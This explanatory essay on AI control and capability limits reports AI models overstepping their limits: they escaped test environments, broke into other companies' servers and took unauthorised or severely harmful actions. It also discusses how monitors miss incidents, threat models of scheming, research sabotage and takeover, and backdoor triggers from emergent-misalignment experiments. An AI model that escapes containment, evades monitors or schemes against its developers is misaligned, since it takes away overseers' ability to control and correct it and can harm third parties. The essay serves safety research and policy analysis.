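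Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic had begun its search because OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Meta's case, like Anthropic's, came from a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A source told CNN (2026) that more capable models now require much more complex tests, which leave more room for mistakes. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would provide a full retrospective.

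Google's case became public last. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models got into three companies' servers in May, reportedly without retrieving any information. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July but did not think it required public disclosure. Google confirmed the break-ins in September. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

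The security firm Irregular ran Google's test and was also Anthropic's partner in the tests that went wrong, so the two companies' cases are not independent evidence that containment fails everywhere. They show that developers who use the same contractor can share its mistakes and misunderstandings.

None of this refutes AI control, because these tests were not designed to contain a model that was working against its developers. But ordinary containment failed at an easier job. Except in OpenAI's case, the models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic took months to notice what its models were doing, even though they did not hide it. A developer in that position has little reason to think it would notice a scheming model, which would try to hide its actions.

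Developers can fix much of this, and Anthropic has started to. It now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed and to monitor each run in real time. It also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment and alerts a human. When Anthropic tried its newer safeguards on the known incidents, the monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Some monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which concerned Anthropic most. A new monitor should at least catch past incidents, but the next one may look different.

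Developers also cannot count on newer models to avoid harmful actions that their environment allows. In a simulated test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time. Sealing the environment is not always possible either. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

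In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and mandatory disclosure of incidents. Mandatory disclosure would have made a difference in Google's case. Containment requirements would help only if someone checked that developers met them, since the developers already believed their test environments were sealed.

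### How capable can a controlled AI be?

The break-ins all involved an AI reaching systems it should have stayed out of, but control researchers worry more about other dangers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (reported in Axios' *First look*, 2026). An alignment roadmap that appeared alongside it in 2026 ranks escape fourth among the threats that control has to prevent, after an AI secretly corrupting the models that come after it, sabotaging safety research, and gaining political influence, in that order. Most of the computing power is inside the leading company, so a misaligned AI would often gain more by staying there than by leaving. Even perfect containment does little to stop an AI from corrupting its successor if its job is to build that successor.

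The roadmap treats control as a way to reach a handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems manage further AI development and its risks. The AIs would then do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. Whether control can last until the handoff depends on two levels of capability.

The handoff threshold (Min-H in the roadmap) is the lowest level of general capability at which an AI could take over this job, if it were also sufficiently aligned. An AI at this level can at least automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work. The threshold depends only on capability, so a scheming AI could reach it as easily as an aligned one.

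The control ceiling (Max-C) is the highest level of capability at which control still works. Above it, either the AI could defeat the safety measures, or the measures would be too expensive or slow for the amount of useful work the developer gets from the AI. The ceiling therefore depends partly on how much money and time the developer has. A developer with a comfortable lead can accept slow, closely supervised AI, so it has a higher ceiling than one in a tight race.

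If the ceiling is above the handoff threshold, a developer can follow the roadmap's default plan, which is to keep its AI under control up to the threshold, then pause and use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy enough for a handoff. If it paused earlier, the AI would be less able to help with this safety work. Going further would probably bring little benefit, because a more capable AI would still have to wait for people to understand and check its work.

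If the ceiling is below the threshold, control alone cannot get a developer from one to the other, because AI in between is too capable to control but not yet capable enough to put in charge. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and getting from the ceiling to the threshold takes four months at full speed. If it goes straight through, it keeps its whole lead, but for four months it runs AI that it can neither contain nor trust. If it waits at the ceiling to look for a way to rule out scheming, each month of waiting leaves one less month to prepare the handoff. After six months the rival will have caught up, and may be less careful.

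When a careful company leads by only 1–12 months, the roadmap favours accepting some loss of control to save time for the handoff. This might be the least bad option, but control then no longer serves its purpose, because the developer is betting that its AI is not scheming, or at least that it won't act in time.

The developer could avoid that bet in several ways. Cheaper and stronger control measures would raise the ceiling, and training AI specifically for safety work could lower the handoff threshold. The developer could also use its controlled AI to find a method that prevents scheming. This method would only have to work up to the handoff threshold, so it would not have to meet Christiano's requirement of scalability. Or the developer could stay below the ceiling and give up on an early handoff, but control would then last only as long as its rivals stopped as well.

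Another option in the roadmap is to enhance human abilities so that people could keep up with AI. The most promising route might be to emulate human brains on computers. With powerful AI and an enormous, well-funded effort, this might take 3–5 years, though the roadmap's estimate is a guess made with very low confidence. No developer with a lead of a year or less could wait that long.

Nobody knows where the ceiling and the threshold are, or which is lower. A developer might overestimate its ceiling, since a higher estimate would spare it an expensive pause.

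Even if the ceiling is higher, control ends at the handoff, and safety then depends on the AI's aims again. The AI would have to be aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. This is a less demanding standard than ambitious alignment, because people would not have to solve the problem for every later generation themselves, but they might be unable to correct a mistake. The roadmap relies on behavioural tests to establish whether an AI is ready, and those tests are weak evidence if the AI is scheming. The developer must therefore rule out scheming in some other way before the handoff, a problem that control had allowed it to postpone.

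If society never made a handoff, it would need control permanently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, think it unlikely that anyone will fully eliminate misalignment and other malfunctions. They want society to hold its vulnerability to them in "perennial suspension" through governance, testing, monitoring and control. That could work only if nobody ever built an AI above the control ceiling.

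The roadmap assumes that the leading company is responsible and that its managers are willing to slow down for several months, but it still regards a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. It also predicts that real companies will behave less sensibly. They will probably pass both levels without deciding to, as people become too slow to follow what the AIs are doing. AI agents already lead some of Anthropic's research, so this gradual handoff is easier to picture than a planned one.

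### Plausible but wrong research

John Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that even if control worked perfectly and no early AI escaped or sabotaged anything, this would remove only a small part of the danger. He thinks early AI of roughly human ability is unlikely to be what kills us. He considers superintelligence much more dangerous, and sees the main job of early AI as helping people work out how to align it.

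Wentworth expects early AI to fail to solve the alignment problem even if it does not intend to deceive. In his scenario, a company asks its AI for a solution, and the AI produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the solution on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The researchers may ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but finding an argument that convinces them is easier than finding a correct solution. Showing that the AI is not scheming would not make its research any better. The company then builds a superintelligence, mistakenly believing that it is aligned.

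One objection is that AI will advance in many small steps, so each generation only has to align the next. Wentworth replies that this makes the task harder for the earliest systems, because their work has to start a chain of correct solutions that extends to superintelligence.

He accepts that a 2–20% chance of successful scheming by early AI is a sensible estimate, but he still doesn't prioritize preventing it, for reasons that invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a scheming early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't, a later superintelligence has a 90% chance of causing one. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Perfect control of the early AI would raise this to only 10%, while better alignment research that cut the later risk from 90% to 80% would raise it to 18%. The comparison is much closer if superintelligence is less dangerous. With a later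 risk of 50%, the chance of survival starts at 45% and rises to 50% with perfect control, or to 54% if the later risk is cut by ten points.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it very unconvincing as an argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thought that stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed robustly good, and that sceptics had to explain why it was safe to ignore this work. He admitted that he had never justified a numerical estimate of its importance, which would require forecasting, for example, whether escaped AIs might push developers into building superintelligence they could not control.

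Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control. This weakens the calculation above, which treats the two risks as separate, because a scheming AI could sabotage the alignment research on which the later risk depends. If preventing this sabotage cut the later risk from 90% to 80%, perfect control would raise the chance of survival from 9% to 20%. But Shlegeris does not count getting good research out of AIs that are *not* scheming as part of control, and Wentworth expects most of the failures there. Shlegeris supports such work as a separate project and says that control was never meant to be a complete plan.

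About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their central disagreement but had not debated it. He expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Other researchers disagree about how much effort control deserves. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* recommends a ratio of around 8:1 in favour of alignment, which would give control about 11% of the two fields' combined effort. (Whether control research takes effort away from alignment, or hides warning shots that would have changed policy, is a further dispute.)

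Wentworth is right that control does not address AIs' honest mistakes, which is a reason to do other work as well. But developers may still need control, because if early AIs scheme, a developer without it may never get usable research from them.

The 2026 break-ins do not settle the question, since Anthropic found no evidence of hidden long-term goals in its cases. But Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned its way to the false conclusion that let it continue its task. An AI that reasoned this way about alignment could badly mislead its developer without scheming.

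Such mistakes could also undermine the handoff. An AI whose safety research is plausible but wrong has not reached the handoff threshold, but a developer that cannot see the errors may believe it has. The developer could then deliberately end control, with every safeguard working as intended, and hand the job to an AI that is not competent to do it.

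## Can limits on capability replace trust in an AI's aims?

Capability limits make an AI less capable or give it fewer resources, whereas AI control surrounds a capable AI with safeguards. Both are meant to work whatever the AI's aims are.

There are three main things to limit. Governments can cap an AI's overall capability, most simply by capping the computing power (compute) used to train it. A developer can keep particular knowledge or skills out of a model. And whoever runs the model can restrict what it may do without approval and which systems it can reach.

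| Limit on | What someone has to measure | Who has to enforce it | How it wears away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | The compute that goes into each model | Governments | Developers learn to get more out of the same compute |
| Knowledge or skills | What the model can do in the dangerous field, even after retraining | The developer, before release | Stronger models work out or look up what is missing |
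| Autonomy and access | What the model can actually reach and do | Whoever runs the model | Users make exceptions, and configurations contain mistakes |

These measurements are only stand-ins for danger. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a model that could take over, so a government would have to guess where to set the cap.

### A fixed cap on training compute

Governments can regulate compute because it depends on physical chips, and only a few factories make the best ones. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a cap would require governments to ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they leave the factory. Rival states would also have to verify one another's compliance, probably under a treaty.

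They would have to do this before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), but running it takes only a few. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well, and a state might never be able to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

A compute cap also weakens over time even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the compute a developer actually uses by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap allows gᵗ times as much effective compute after t years. With g = 3, a developer who obeys the cap could, after five years, train a model that would have taken 3⁵ = 243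 times the permitted compute when the cap began.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, which is consistent with a g of about 3. That study covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, also includes the later stages and gives a best guess of 10 for g, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At 10, the cap allows 100,000 times as much effective compute after five years.

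The last column of this table gives the time until 100 GPUs could do a training job that takes 100,000 GPUs at the start.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Effective compute under the cap after 5 years | Years until 100 GPUs are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 times | 10 |
| 3 | 243 times | 6.3 |
| 10 | 100,000 times | 3 |
| 50 | 312.5 million times | 1.8 |

With a range this wide, a government could not tell whether small clusters would become dangerous in two years or in ten. Progress on small clusters may be near the fast end of the range, because their users only have to copy what has already been done on large ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the algorithmic efficiency of reaching an existing level of capability improves about 60-fold a year.

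A cap would still slow AI down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If g is 10, effective compute currently grows 50-fold a year, and a cap would cut that to tenfold. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability, five years of progress at the present rate would take about eight and a half years under the cap, or about twelve if g is 3.

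The cap might also reduce g itself. Epoch AI discusses experiments in which replacing an older network design with the one behind today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in small training runs, but by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. If many improvements help mainly at large scale, a ban on larger runs would also slow progress in efficiency. On the other hand, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. This evidence is too limited for me to give a number, but a cap probably lowers g without bringing it close to 1.

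Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months. They could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but this would be far less effective once AI systems did the research.

Governments would also have to decide which compute counts toward a cap. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company made its October 2026 model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training. Post-training is everything that follows pretraining, including practice on tasks with automatic scoring. The score on Moonshot's test of hacking ability rose from 33% to 81%. A cap that counted only pretraining compute would not have covered any of the training that produced this improvement.

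Developers can further improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, and a cap on training does not limit this. Doing so also keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold each year.

### Removing one skill from a general model

Moonshot's 81% would have been higher if the company had not deliberately tried to lower it. K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and modify them. Moonshot cannot recall the copies or monitor what people do with them. It also could not count on its models to refuse harmful requests. K3 readily helped the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart develop exploits when they tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi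 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

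*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for K3. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain over K3. That fraction may slightly understate their effect, because the uncut version was already close to the maximum score, and the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But a model that solves four out of five of these tasks is still very capable at hacking.

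Most of the skill must have come from something Moonshot kept. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code closely, notice where the programmer's assumptions fail and keep trying things until one works. Those abilities also make it good at fixing bugs. A developer that wants a model to be excellent at programming can leave hacking out of its training, but the model will work out much of it anyway.

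Moonshot made its cuts only in the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Filtering from the start might have produced a larger drop, so the result does not show that removal always fails.

### Knowledge in removable parts

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, intervened from the start of training. They wanted a single model that could offer advanced virology knowledge to a vetted biosecurity lab and withhold it from everyone else. Training a separate model on filtered data for each kind of customer would also control access, but it would be far too expensive.

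A method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer of a network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next word. The training algorithm updates the module more often than the general weights, and sometimes freezes the general weights, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. During training on ordinary text, the algorithm occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well whichever modules it has later. The developer can then delete the virology module to remove that knowledge.

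Deleting dangerous knowledge from a model does not depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic points out that training a model to refuse and screening its outputs both leave the knowledge in the model, where a determined attacker may still be able to extract it.

The researchers first tried GRAM on two million children's stories, with separate modules for four of the 48 topics. With a topic's module deleted, the model performed almost exactly like one that had never seen stories on that topic. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, plus small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. With one training run in place of five, deleting modules removed the model's knowledge of these subjects nearly as well as leaving the data out, and general performance stayed close to normal.

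The researchers also tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge with further training. GRAM and ordinary data filtering both resisted this well. A model treated with a method meant to remove knowledge after training recovered almost all of it, which suggests the method had only suppressed the knowledge. LoRA, which adds small trainable components to a filtered model, matched GRAM in the main tests but performed worse when the researchers switched on several components at once.

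GRAM did particularly well with incomplete labels, which matters because nobody can label a whole internet's worth of text correctly. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through as ordinary text, whereas GRAM keeps all its modules active for such text, and the virology module learns much of it.

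These are good results for small models. The largest had 5 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions.

The study measured removal by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted virology text as well as the model did after deletion. By this measure, removal improved with scale, but larger models still knew more virology after deletion than smaller ones. Suppose that deletion always leaves a model where an ordinary one is a tenth of the way through training. A later model with a hundred times the effective compute of the first would then know as much virology after deletion as an ordinary model with ten times the first model's compute. With g at 10, a developer could reach that hundredfold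 increase in two years without using more chips. Because the gap between ordinary models and those with deletion widens as models grow, this would take longer, but a developer would still have to test every new model's actual capabilities.

Those tests would have to involve real tasks. GRAM's scores measure how well a model predicts text, and Moonshot's model shows that removing text about hacking can leave a model with most of its ability to hack.

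### Are useful and dangerous abilities separable?

Many people doubt that capability limits can work because the same abilities are both useful and dangerous. Knowledge of virology, for example, helps one lab make a vaccine and another make a worse virus. GRAM addresses this by giving the virology module to some users and not to others. But vetting a lab doesn't reveal the aims of the AI its staff are using. If that AI, which now has knowledge of virology, might be scheming, the staff have to control it just as carefully as before.

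The objection is more serious where a dangerous ability is made up of general ones. It seems that specialist knowledge can be removed with fairly little effect on other abilities. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* describes an experiment that removed medical knowledge from a model with 1.8 billion weights by filtering individual words and word fragments out of its training data. Matching an unfiltered model in medicine would then have taken about 7,000 times as much compute, yet the model kept its abilities in related fields. Hacking was much harder to separate from K3.1 Pro's other abilities. An AI that tried to take over would probably depend most on planning, persuasion and skill at AI research. These abilities also make a general AI worth paying for, and developers have no separate set of planning data that they could leave out.

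A capable model can also make up for what it was never taught, perhaps by finding a textbook online or by reasoning from the chemistry and biology that the developer chose to keep.

Removing an AI's knowledge of a few specialist subjects could prevent a lot of harm from human misuse, so the objection is only partly right about misuse. It is mostly right about takeover, because removing enough general ability to make takeover impossible would leave the developer with something closer to a system built for one task from the start.

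### Autonomy and access

People can still restrict how an AI uses an ability that nobody can remove. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* summarises guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on doing this. Before connecting an AI agent to real systems, the Centre advises, organisations should decide matters such as who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The Centre also recommends least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its job requires.

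Least privilege works well for small jobs. An agent that answers questions about opening hours does not need access to the payroll. But the rule gives much less protection when an agent writes a developer's code or helps run the developer's systems, since those jobs need broad access.

Limits on access also fail if nobody checks that they are configured correctly, as happened in most of the 2026 break-ins. Kimi K3 likewise got onto the internet from a British test environment through a configuration flaw, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026).

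Limits on autonomy slow work down, which gives users a reason to relax them. Removing the waits for human input that Pistillo and colleagues describe could make Claude sessions up to five times as fast. A manager who has approved 500 harmless requests in a row will also be tempted to approve the next one without reading it. The developer of a closed model can insist on some limits because it controls the servers the model runs on, but each user of an open-weight model decides whether to keep them.

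### How soon do others catch up?

A developer can limit its own models for as long as it likes, but this doesn't limit other developers' models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long it takes for a similar model to become available to everyone, by taking the benchmark score of the best open-weight model and finding when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they were released.

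Suppose the company with the best public model decides that anything more capable would be too dangerous, and stops. If open-weight developers keep up their pace, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model about three months later, and a more capable one soon after. Closed rivals might get there sooner.

Three months may be too short. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, compared with four to six months on public ones, so public benchmarks may make open models look more capable than they are. Companies also have unreleased models that may have reached the same scores earlier,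 and followers might slow down if they no longer had a leader to copy. Even with these corrections, a limit that only one company adopts probably lasts months rather than years.

Limiting a single skill may cause no delay. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test, so people could already download a better hacking assistant than the model Moonshot had weakened.

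Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting the hacking abilities of one company's models no longer makes much difference, because open-weight models are catching up. This slightly overstates the case, since even a few months' delay gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. According to Maier, Moonshot used such a delay to help justify releasing K3.1 Pro, partly on the grounds that it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But this limit rises as closed models improve, so it sets no fixed cap on how good open-weight models can become at hacking.

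## Can narrow systems deliver what general AI promises?

Removing a dangerous ability from a general model is difficult, so some researchers would rather build narrow systems than powerful general agents. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins could help cure diseases without being able to plan a takeover.

This fallback works only if narrow systems do enough of what people want from general AI, and if they stay narrow. The main proposals differ a lot in what they would restrict.

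### Tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to stop anyone from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. A system that lacks at least one of these properties can count as tool AI, provided people can control it.

A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is extremely capable, but only at Go. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead of general AI, Aguirre calls systems with only one of these three properties the least problematic. He would also allow systems with two, such as a highly capable general adviser that only answers questions, but these would need much more careful management.

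A takeover would probably require all three properties. The AI would have to understand many fields, outperform the people defending against it and act for a long time without anyone's approval. A narrow system can still surprise its makers, but only within its field. As Aguirre points out, a top chess program makes moves no human could predict, yet it only plays chess. With general models, even the range of abilities is unpredictable. GPT-4's developers trained it to predict text, and it acquired abilities they had neither intended nor foreseen.

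Aguirre also wants people to make the important decisions, and he wants a guarantee for whatever the AI does on its own, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the system down. In 2025 this was feasible only for fairly short programs and simple properties, though he expected AI to make such proofs much easier. But a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. In most of the 2026 break-ins the networks were not sealed, so a proof that an agent could not escape from a sealed network would not have prevented them.

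Aguirre concedes in a footnote that the forbidden combination is hard to avoid. Improving one property tends to improve the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because the general adviser is probably the most valuable tool he would allow, and making it autonomous would turn it into what he wants to ban.

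### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which people get general capabilities from many AI services that each perform a bounded task. One of these services develops new ones, so the collection can keep growing without any single AI that improves itself. Drexler put no limit on what the collection as a whole can do, and meant it to be as general as AGI (artificial general intelligence).

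The restrictions apply to each service. Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job is to turn one text into another, and the job ends when it delivers the result. Its developers can control what information it receives, erase its memory after each job, and have separately built services check its work.

Drexler thought such a system would have little reason to seek power. The usual argument that an AI would seek power assumes it has long-term goals, since money or computers acquired today are useful for almost anything later. They are of little use to a system whose only goal is to finish a translation in the next three seconds. But Drexler's argument assumes that the system has learned the bounded goal its developers intended. The agent that ignored the coin and went to the coin's old location had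 learned something else, although its training looked successful.

He also argued that developers would have little incentive to build autonomous general agents, because services would offer the same benefits. But he thought that advanced services would make such agents easier to create, and that people probably would create them unless someone actively prevented it. He warned that interacting services might start to behave like an agent, and conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

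Companies now sell AI as a service and often split large jobs among many AI agents. But these agents are frequently copies of the same general model, whereas Drexler imagined diverse specialists. This weakens one of his best safeguards, having systems check each other's work, because copies may well miss the same mistakes.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio would keep an AI's intelligence general but remove its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world ("affordances"). The proposed Scientist AI has no goals and can only estimate probabilities.

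The design has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct. Each theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Every additional bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight and has to fit the data much better to end up with the same weight.

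The inference machine averages over all plausible theories, which makes it cautious. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. One predicts that a new chemical is harmless, and the other predicts a 20% chance of a disaster. An AI trained in the ordinary way might settle on the first theory and report no danger, but the inference machine would average the two predictions and report a 10% risk, which is enough to call off the experiment.

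Scientist AI would also treat human writing as evidence about the world instead of imitating it. If a document claims that a medicine works, the system would have to explain why someone wrote that, and the medicine working is only one possible explanation. This is meant to stop it from picking up the goals and deceptions of the people whose text it learns from.

A prediction can still influence events. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose may keep their supporters at home. The researchers would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect.

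In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a formal version of the argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The central idea, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is that training never rewards the predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. The paper argues that, under its assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce such a predictor.

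The risk of disaster depends heavily on those assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster requires ten false answers that all point in the same direction, each with a 1% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance of all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. If a single hidden goal would cause all ten, and there is a 1% chance that the predictor has that goal, the chance of disaster is 1%. A predictor with a hidden goal might also answer accurately throughout training so that people would use it. LawZero has good reason to expect such goals to be rare, since its training would not encourage them, but that expectation does not help detect one.

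Scientist AI is an unusual fallback because its safety depends on training that reliably produces an honest predictor, which is close to solving alignment for one kind of AI. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions, and says its argument does not cover human misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that people build on top of the predictor.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What it leaves unrestricted | How people could still get a dangerous agent |
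|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre: tool AI | High autonomy, generality and capability in one system | Any one of the three, and two with great care | They give a capable general adviser the power to act |
| Drexler: AI services | The task, time and information of each service | What all the services can do together | They order one from the services, or the services interact badly |
| Bengio and colleagues: Scientist AI | Goals, and any action except estimating probabilities | Knowledge and reasoning | They ask what an agent would do, and then do it |

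### Why tools become agents

Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn even Scientist AI into an agent. A program repeatedly asks it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. The combined system behaves as if it had that goal, even though Scientist AI itself still has none.

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that people would keep turning tool AIs into agents because agents perform better. One of his reasons is economic. A person who has to approve each step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If Claude sessions spend 80% of their time waiting for human input, as Anthropic has estimated, even an infinitely fast model would finish them only 1.25 times as fast. People also become less useful as supervisors as the AI improves. In chess tournaments that allowed computer assistance,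 human players at first made the important choices, but eventually they mostly added mistakes.

Branwen's other reason is that agents can learn more efficiently because they choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug works only above some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and an AI has to find that dose to within a milligram. With randomly chosen doses, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. If it can choose each dose, it can start at 500 and keep halving the remaining range, so ten tests are enough. Similarly, AlphaGo learned from human games at first but became superhuman by playing against itself.

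Branwen adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can decide not to act. That is true of the best possible agent, but nobody knows how to guarantee that the agents people can actually build will refrain from acting when they should. Many of the "actions" he lists happen inside the computation, such as deciding which part of an image to examine more closely. These make an AI more intelligent without giving it any power over the world, so Scientist AI could use them too. It could also suggest which dose to test next and leave the test to a person.

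The economic prediction has held up very well. Developers trained language models to predict text, then connected them to tools, then trained them to do long jobs on their own. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that agents make business sense and users want them. Even LawZero is researching agentic extensions of its predictor.

The prediction about intelligence was only partly right. Today's models got most of their general knowledge by passively predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how one would train a tool. But practice at tasks then made them much better, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking.

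AI systems have remained tools in fields where something other than human approval holds up the work. A biologist who gets a predicted protein structure in minutes may still need months in the laboratory, so letting the AI act alone would save little time. The incentive to let AI act alone is much stronger in software, where an agent can write, run and correct a program without waiting for anything physical. That incentive also applies to AI research, where a misaligned agent could do some of the worst damage.

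### A narrow job does not make a narrow system

A company could try to satisfy a rule favouring narrow AI by giving a general model a single job. Experiments on emergent misalignment show one way this can go wrong. Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

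Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. The model had apparently learned something more general from the original examples, roughly that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users. In another version of the training examples, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. The resulting model was misaligned when the trigger was present but seemed almost entirely normal otherwise, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

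Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Even a model with only 500 million weights was affected. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes a likely mechanism. Some patterns of activity inside the model correspond to kinds of characters, and the harmful training had strengthened a pattern for a toxic character. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the effect.

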